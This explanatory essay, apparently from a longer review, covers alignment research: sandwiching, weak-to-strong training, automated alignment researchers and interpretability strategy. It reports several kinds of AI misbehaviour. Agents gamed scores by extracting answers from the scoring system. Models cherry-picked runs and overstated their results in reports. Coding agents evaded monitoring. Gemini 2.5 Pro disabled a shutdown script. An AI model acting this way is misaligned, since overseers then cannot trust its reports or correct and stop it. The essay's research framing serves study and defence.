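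It is unclear whether anyone has run Marks's test with an auditing agent. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) describes a similar test on Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have the knowledge. The study tested ways to get true answers and detect false ones. This is easier than discovering an unknown fault, because the researchers already knew what information the models were withholding.

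Dropping the usual conversation format was one of the most reliable ways to get true answers, and it also worked on much larger models. AuditBench's best tool works the same way. This is some evidence that at least one method works on more than planted faults. However, these developers deliberately trained the censorship into their models, so it may differ from a fault that arises by accident.

Auditing agents have found unplanned behaviour in real models, such as the tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into blissful spiritual talk, which Anthropic's agent noticed. But a discovery like that doesn't reveal how many other faults the agent missed. To measure this, researchers need a separate record of what a model does in use. One possible source is the data that Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined. It covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, with serious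 cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of falsely reporting success in a similar share. An auditor could examine the same agents without seeing those sessions, and researchers could then check whether its report mentioned either fault.

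## Rehearsing the supervision of AI that knows more than its supervisors

Whoever plants the fault in an auditing game can check the auditors' answers, but the people supervising a very capable AI system may have nobody to check their judgments. For example, an assistant might write a million lines of complicated code that none of its supervisors could have written. They would still have to decide whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run and whether the assistant has described it honestly.

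Researchers can rehearse the problem with existing models by choosing supervisors who know less than the model does about a subject where somebody else knows the answers. The supervisors can be people or a weaker model.

### Putting the model between novices and experts

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) starts with the example of health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had learned from a vast amount of text about illness, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra asked how people without medical training could get that advice from it.

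Her proposal became known as *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group trains or questions the model, without help from the more capable group, until they trust its answers. The more capable group then judges how well the first group did. A game like Go would not be useful for this, because nobody has to judge the program's moves.

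In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with ten paid participants. Five answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other five answered questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a limit of five minutes per question that made competent readers non-experts. Everyone could question a chatbot with 52 billion weights in any way they liked. Published answer keys replaced the experts.

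| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. They also learned to ask about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time to spot contradictions. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

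But they also accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. When the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. Supervisors without an answer key wouldn't have known they were overconfident.

The experiment was also easier than the real problem in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best participant in each group, who had done better alone than the model. Including them would have violated the sandwiching requirement that the model outperform unaided participants, but leaving them out made it harder to see when the model fails to help.

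Commenters on Cotra's essay doubted that the method would address the real difficulty. One compared it to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. People have had this problem for centuries, yet the commenter still expected an owner who knew the law to get a much better contract than one who didn't. The commenter also warned that a project judged only by human feedback would produce things that look good to supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger, which is why she wanted the experts kept out of training entirely. She thought trying to solve sandwiching problems could lead to the new ideas her critic considered necessary.

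Cotra was less sure about an AI that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. She considered it a weakness that none of her proposed projects was designed to expose such an AI, but hoped that milder versions of the behaviour would appear first in models too weak to do much harm.

Sandwiching also becomes harder to arrange as models improve, because researchers need experts who are still better than the model. Cotra hoped that techniques that had worked in many sandwiching experiments without using the experts' knowledge would probably keep working once no such experts existed, but no sandwiching experiment can test this.

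### Letting a weak model teach a strong one

Experiments with people are slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisors with a small language model, so that they could run the experiment as often as they liked. Their procedure, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. Train a weak model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
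2. Train a strong model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The main score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (result of weak teaching − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's best result − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. If it copied the weak model exactly, including its mistakes, its PGR would be 0.

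The score amplifies noise when the gap is small. With a gap of 20 points, one more point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR, but with a gap of four points it adds 0.25. Nobody can calculate the PGR without the correct answers, which supervisors won't have in the target problem.

A student model can outdo the teacher whose labels it is trained to match. A large model has usually learned a good deal about a task from ordinary text, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do, and imperfect labels can be enough for that. The student may also fail to copy some of the teacher's mistakes because they are hard to imitate.

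Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero with the weakest teachers to above 40% when teacher and student were close in ability. The share was lowest, at around 10%, for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This task is the closest of the three to real supervision, because it is what reward models do.

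Two simple changes each helped in some cases but not all. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between the two models was largest. In chess, results improved when each model taught a slightly larger one, through two intermediate sizes.

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the real case, both of which could make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they might learn to copy human mistakes. A model that did this would be the *human simulator* from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting small models' mistakes, which made this failure unusually easy to avoid. Second, the students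 had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks, whereas a future model's most advanced knowledge may not appear in any text it has read.

They took a small step towards removing the second difference by using AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, to teach a newer vision model originally trained without labels. The student did much better than AlexNet. To address the first difference, they suggested having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results were similar.

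Later theory has clarified when these experiments should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's performance that depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and on how closely training makes the student fit the teacher's labels. It also proves that, for one type of problem and under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This could be useful to real supervisors because they can easily measure disagreement without correct answers, but they would need some other reason to believe the assumptions.

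### Agents that raise the score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the whole problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chatbot answers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same dataset for five days, sharing ideas and code on a forum, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

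The agents worked best when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to each example. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score instead of about four times. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

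The improvement carried over only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers tried just one method, another of the agents', on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's normal training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance, though they suspect that they applied the method too simply. Nobody has shown that the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 helps to train a commercial model.

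The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction and resubmitting. If the score went up, the new answer was right.

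Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and added safeguards, but the agents found new tricks. Some of the shortcuts also worked on a separate test set with harder questions, so that set didn't catch them all. They recommend testing the agents' methods on completely new datasets. They conclude that the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

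### An AI that does alignment research

Weak-to-strong training was part of a larger plan. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an "alignment MVP", an AI that does alignment research, of the kind Carlsmith later argued for. OpenAI adopted a version of this proposal in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

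The team published the weak-to-strong experiments that December. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. This ended the four-year plan in its first year, before anyone could tell whether it was technically possible. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. He moved to Anthropic, where he and another of the team's researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, helped build the agents that scored 0.97.

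Carlsmith warns that developers might reach this milestone too late to use it, or never reach it. For example, they might fail to get good alignment research from an AI that could do it. He considers this possibility especially important because he expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, which it would eventually need in order to align its own successors. So before a loss of control, somebody would probably have had an AI that could do this research.

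The AI might deliberately sabotage its work or do less than its best. But Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail even if the AI has no such aims. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, and developers might not do the tedious work of adapting a model to it. More basically, they might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. An AI trained on their judgements could then learn to produce papers that merely impress them, or they could receive an important result and not know how to interpret it.

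Carlsmith argues that researchers may find an AI's work harder to judge than a colleague's work at the same level, because they usually know something about how the colleague produced it. They may have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to find the truth, which makes it safer to trust parts they haven't checked. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they must examine its output more closely. They also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, which suggests that close examination may not settle whether the AI's work is good.

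He proposes starting with research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using the resulting AI to improve the methods for judging everything else. He is somewhat reassured that AI companies face similar difficulties when they automate other research and will spend heavily on solving them, though they may solve them too late for alignment.

People could keep checking the research even after an AI became better at it than they were. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a complete *hand-off*, in which people no longer contribute to the research's safety or quality. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers an even broader transfer, in which AIs also make strategic decisions and manage other risks. It recommends doing this, if at all, with AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, and only if they aren't scheming and are good at tasks such as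 aligning their successors. A high score on one research problem doesn't show that an AI meets either of these last two conditions.

### Ten failures with existing benchmarks

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested what should be the easiest part of the plan. They chose ten faults that already had public benchmarks, including flattery, deception and inventing facts, and had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduced them. Each method had to train an open model with two to seven billion weights in about half an hour. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

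For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, so they couldn't do well overall by improving some benchmarks and ignoring others. If a method achieved half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33, but the geometric mean would be zero. When the researchers gave the agents just one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalise.

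For all ten faults, the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Their methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case reduced misbehaviour in conversations with an automated auditing agent. The audit is better evidence than the unseen benchmark, because the researchers used the benchmark to choose which methods to test further. The faults did not disappear, and in comparisons on flattery the full system achieved between 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

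Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting an agent with a human idea didn't change its final score. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result mainly as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

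The methods may also have damaged the models. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

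In the most realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This only slightly resembles a weaker model supervising a stronger one, because Sonnet 5 relied on the audit to judge the results and had no other way to notice faults that the audit missed.

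### When agents report on their own work

Research ability and honest reporting are separate, and an automated researcher needs both. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a method for training language models that would match one from a recent paper neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

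Both models' reports suggested otherwise. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report didn't mention them. Both reports also presented existing ideas as new. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional, but they had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

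Running a method many times and reporting only the best result is an effective way to inflate its score. Suppose a useless method's results vary randomly from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. A single run is as likely to look worse than the baseline as better, but the best of 20 runs will look about 1.9 points better on average. The agents working on weak-to-strong training did this in 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found among 1,601 methods. A supervisor can catch it without understanding the method, by rerunning the winning method several times and averaging the new results.

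Bad judgement is harder to catch. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a "shadow evaluation", in which agents attempted the research questions from studies that weren't yet public. The agents managed the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing and persisted with approaches that weren't working. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

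The original researchers could judge these papers because they had done the work themselves, so they could serve as the experts in a sandwiching experiment. People from another field would supervise the agents and decide which papers to accept, and the original researchers would then check how often those decisions were wrong. This would be a closer rehearsal for supervising an automated researcher than either multiple-choice questions or a performance gap recovered (PGR) score.

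### Which problems to hand over

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay on automating alignment research, offers five questions for choosing among research problems. The essay is mainly about what makes a problem suitable for AI labour, so its advice differs from the general rules for deciding what to attempt first.

- **Could the work look successful without being useful?** If researchers don't know what to measure, faster work may only produce more papers that nobody can evaluate. This can happen even if the AI is honest and people still choose the experiments.
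- **Can many agents work on it at once?** A thousand agents can try a thousand training methods, but they may not help much with a theory in which each step depends on the last.
- **Does it contain short tasks?** Agents can take over work that divides into pieces of a few hours well before they can run a project lasting months. This differs from the previous question, because a project can have many independent parts that each take a long time.
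- **How directly does it help to align superintelligence?** Agents could spend years on a problem harder than the one that developers need to solve.
- **Will AI companies recognise its value?** They will probably control most of the AI labour, and may not spend it on research that they find obscure.

The ten faults do well on the first three questions, since agents can test hundreds of methods in parallel and a benchmark scores each one. They do less well on the fourth, because people already knew how to measure all ten. Weak-to-strong training could do better on that question. Anthropic suggests that a method that worked across many subjects could train agents to judge less measurable research, such as whether a proposed project is worth doing. That would be one way to carry out Carlsmith's plan of starting with research that people can check, but it needs a method that transfers far more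 reliably than the ones the agents have found.

Conceptual work on what intelligence or agency is may be more important for superintelligence than problems on which agents can be scored, but it is hard to divide and judge, and companies may not see why they should pay for it. If companies choose problems mainly because agents can raise the score, they will keep postponing this work. One reader of the essay estimated about a 14% chance that AI labour would be enough for a good future without people solving the obvious alignment problems themselves.

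## Choosing and dropping goals in interpretability research

Human researchers can also spend a long time raising a score that has little to do with their goal. A team at Google DeepMind concluded it had done this for part of 2024. The team works on *interpretability*, the attempt to understand a neural network from its internal workings. It later published an account of what went wrong and a procedure for choosing and dropping goals. Some others in the field think the procedure gives up too much.

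### Reading a network like a program

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the ambitious version of interpretability to reverse engineering a program, working back from the raw instructions a computer runs to source code people can read. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems in language models, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

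"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" began with a much smaller problem than explaining a full language model. It studied models that had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and lacked the ordinary neurons that larger models also contain. It found a component in these models, the "induction head", that helps explain how a model learns from the text in its prompt.

The neurons researchers had left out were harder to interpret. If each neuron responded to one concept, researchers could label them all and use the labels to work out what the network was doing. But one neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many others also seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

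The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with its own combination of neuron activations. In an example from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons represent five concepts, and neither stands for a concept by itself. "Dog" is 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

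### What a sparse autoencoder does

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of *features*, each with its own combination of neurons, and tries to rebuild the first network's internal numbers, *x*, from a few of them:

*x* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> is the first feature's combination of neurons and *f*<sub>1</sub> is how strongly that feature is present. In the usual form, training minimises

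(reconstruction error) + λ × (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The second term penalizes using many features, so most of the strengths end up at zero. Suppose the two neurons read 1 and 0.5, and "heart" is 0.5 on both. The autoencoder could rebuild these numbers from "dog" plus "heart", at a total strength of 2, or from "apple" alone, at a total strength of 1, so it will use "apple". That is wrong if the text was about a dog's heart, but the method relies on such collisions being rare in a network with thousands of neurons.

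Researchers judged autoencoders by their reconstruction error and their number of active features, which trade off against each other. Suppose a network's activity at some point combines three strong concepts and 30 faint ones. An autoencoder that uses three features, one for each strong concept, is easy to read but loses the faint ones, while one that uses all 33 reconstructs the activity more accurately but gives the reader eleven times as much to understand. So researchers plotted error against the number of active features, and counted a new design as an improvement if it had less error for the same number. A recent decomposition of GPT-2 typically had 10 to 20 features active per token in one part of the model (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*).

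### Why better scores taught the team so little

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the DeepMind team's work on this method during much of 2024. New designs reduced the error. Reaching zero would have been a triumph, but nobody expected that, and nobody could say what a smaller error meant, such as whether halving it would help anyone catch a deceptive model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of plan, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

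By the earlier reasoning with Bayes' rule, each reduction in reconstruction error was almost no evidence that autoencoders would be useful for safety, because engineers could probably have achieved it even if autoencoders would never be useful.

The team learned more when it tested the method on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than a *probe*, a classifier trained directly on a network's internal activations, but this mostly turned out to be wrong. Another group found that classifiers built on autoencoders detected personal information better than probes did, except on English-only data, where they did worse. Attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also went badly. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, autoencoders did no better than a direction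 calculated from a single pair of prompts.

Autoencoders were, however, good at finding things that nobody was looking for, such as signals for whether a model knows any facts about the person or place it is reading about. The team concluded that they are useful for this kind of exploration, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset of examples and use a simpler method. It cut back its work on autoencoders because the method no longer seemed to justify so much of the field's effort. The team could not have reached these conclusions from the reconstruction score, which measured the quality of an autoencoder's copy but not what the copy was useful for.

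### The team's procedure

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025 is meant to make this kind of mistake harder:

1. Name a stepping-stone goal, which they call a "North Star". "Stop models acting differently when tested" is one. It concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly.
2. Choose a task on a present model that tracks the goal, such as suppressing test awareness in a model that already shows it. The team should ask whether success would really make it believe it was closer to the goal. If not, it needs another task.
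3. Try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. Invent a new method only after these have failed.
4. Explore freely if there is no obvious task, but set a time limit, and look for a task at the end of it.
5. Keep looking for ways to do well on the task without getting closer to the goal, and change the task when it stops tracking the goal.

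A student project the team supervised shows the first three steps. The goal was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as signs that the model is in training. For their task, the students used data in which every example contained such a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found one that worked, which was to remove the unwanted concept from the model's internal activity during training. The goal stayed the same, while the dataset changed a little and the method changed several times.

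A task can be as simple as making a prediction, as long as the prediction isn't only about interpretability's own concepts. A feature that appears to represent test awareness is weak evidence. Steering a model with a direction made from test-related prompts and finding that it commits blackmail more often is better evidence, because the result could easily have been different.

### A model that resisted being shut down

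The team's favourite argument for simple methods comes from its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through maths problems in a terminal and used a command to request each new one. The team told it that a later request would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions included the words "please let us shut you down".

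A model sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of problems. This looked like self-preservation, which would be alarming. Instead of trying to trace the behaviour through the network, which takes a lot of resources in a model that size, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused by its instructions, because it had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. If that was right, removing the conflict should remove the resistance. The team added a statement that shutdown took priority over everything else, and stopped investigating when the model complied every time.

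The answer covers one model in one situation. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the extra statement. Nanda and colleagues couldn't examine those models' internals, and could only speculate that a model trained heavily on programming treats a shutdown script as another problem to solve.

Reading a model's reasoning also works only as long as the model writes it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The easiest method on the list may be getting worse as the models become more worrying.

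### Deciding when to stop

For open-ended work, the DeepMind team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and drops it if nothing suggests that it is. Researchers set the time limit before they start. Every few days they ask what they have found and whether they have been sidetracked, and at the end they discuss the work, ideally with somebody outside the project. If they still have no task, they can extend the limit once. Research with slower experiments gets a longer limit.

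Whether a team should drop ideas quickly depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a team can always recognise a good one after 25 weeks. In a 50-week year, a patient team tries two ideas and has a 19% chance of finding at least one good one. An impatient team can try 25 by dropping each idea after two weeks unless the idea shows promise. If half of all good ideas show promise that early, and bad ones never do, the impatient team has a 72% chance. The patient team does better only if fewer than about 8% of good ideas show promise within two weeks.

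The calculation treats all good ideas as equally valuable, which is partly why it seems to favour impatience so strongly. The usual objection is that the most valuable ideas are the slowest. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what mechanics or evolution would be useful for, and would have had little reason to start if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Ngo argues against auditing scores on similar grounds. AlphaFold is a smaller example, since its second version performed worse than the first for at least six months.

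Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised an interpretability project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a direction inside the model that seemed to correspond to the character. This finally gave them a testable question, which was whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to trick. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a task. They attribute its success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is nearly always something to find. They don't expect most of their readers to have either advantage.

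The DeepMind team also concedes that short time limits may cause the field to miss some breakthroughs, and it wants some researchers to keep working from curiosity. Its claim is about the next researcher to choose a project, because it thinks too many people already follow their curiosity, which is more fun. It is hard to check whether too many do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the pragmatic approach, and the DeepMind team admits that it can't easily tell how many people are still attempting complete reverse-engineering.

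### Whether the field has given up

Some critics see the change as part of a wider loss of nerve, in which safety researchers look for small reductions in risk instead of trying to solve alignment. The team replies that it still aims to make advanced AI go well, which it thinks doesn't require the complete reverse-engineering it has given up on. Others add that most progress in the world comes from small gains. This is the same disagreement as the one about partial solutions. Someone who thinks a 90% solution is as fatal as none won't be impressed by a series of small improvements, and the team's experience with autoencoders gives them no reason to change their mind.

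A narrower complaint is that interpretability tools take more work than rewording a prompt, yet this procedure requires them to outperform it. That seems to me harder to answer, or at least it would if the field were larger.

Researchers will tend to abandon work that teaches them something about networks but never outperforms other methods. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding directly, as an auditing game does, and that they would welcome a complicated method if it verifiably worked.

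Any chosen task is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such confessions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team plans to keep looking for flaws in its tasks, but it gives no rule for recognising when progress on a task no longer means progress toward the goal.

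The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests a partial safeguard, which is to adjust the method until it suppresses test awareness and then measure the blackmail rate without trying to change it. Several of the directions that researchers tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it commit blackmail. If they had searched for the direction that produced the most blackmail, they could have created the misbehaviour they were trying to measure.

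### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which gives an incomplete and often misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger may suddenly see that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks the difference matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were scheming.

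His other argument is that a developer who knows why a safety method works has some idea of which changes in future models would break it, while one who only tried settings until the problem went away does not.

Gao agrees that the field needs measurements, and he thinks it has good ones. One test replaces a network's internal numbers with numbers predicted from a written explanation of each feature, then checks whether the network still performs as well. Another checks whether a *circuit*, the small part of a network thought to produce a behaviour, is necessary and sufficient for that behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. Gao also sees progress on weaker versions. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has explained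 behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in new models it trained to be easy to read.

These tests are better than reconstruction error in one way, because a perfect score would be informative, but a middling score has the same problem as before. If explanations preserve 40% of a network's performance, nobody knows whether the missing 60% includes whatever would cause the network to act against its developers.

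A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal made sense, because a model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter asked how settling for good answers to particular questions would differ from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter replied that the pragmatic approach can ultimately achieve less, because once developers use an internal signal to choose between models, they start to favour models that hide it. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause without using the signal to select models. This commenter considered a research plan promising if it could produce useful results after ten years and a great deal of AI labour.

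### Single neurons reconsidered

In autumn 2026 the ambitious side received some unexpected support from Cammarata, who argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. He had helped to find some of that evidence, and works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

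He also looked at modern language models, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In one model, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI explained only about 1.7% of neurons. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings have related meanings that grew out of each other. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns against treating the 90% as a precise score or optimising it, because it depends on what counts as one job.

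Several other groups have reported similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the same name, "John", for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, they found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

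Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came close to running Gao's first test. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, then used the description to predict the neuron's strong activity. Replacing the real activity with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They also found that discarding the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they examined raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

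This second result looks less encouraging in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read that many labels for each token.

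Labels are also only part of a program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes connections between readable parts of a network that appear to do something but are irrelevant or even harmful to its behaviour. Researchers have to identify these connections before they can understand the rest. Other experts remain unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

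If Cammarata is right, though, much of the work on autoencoders tried to untangle something that was never badly tangled. Years of better reconstruction scores would not have revealed this, because the scores compared one autoencoder with another. The DeepMind procedure might not have revealed it either. Cammarata spent many months on the question, much of it studying an old image model that is very different from the current systems the DeepMind team recommends studying.

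### What Anthropic decided to work on

In 2025 Anthropic set a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, as quoted by Longterm Wiki. This is closer to the pragmatic approach than to reverse-engineering, since a tool could detect a problem without explaining the whole network. The target has a deadline, but as with auditing released models, nobody can tell when a tool has found most of the problems.

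On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as monitoring reasoning that models don't write down and finding out why models misbehaved in real incidents. It is keeping some basic science, including work on how models generalise.

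Two of the leading teams have moved towards a more pragmatic approach within about a year. This is good evidence of what they consider urgent, but weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the growing need for help with present models, and a team could accept all of them and still believe that full understanding is achievable.

The neuron findings support the other side on a different point, because they make superposition look less serious. Superposition was one of the obstacles that made complete reverse-engineering look out of reach to the DeepMind team. The other obstacles remain, such as networks' tendency to compensate when researchers switch off a part, and the long chains of actions that agents take.

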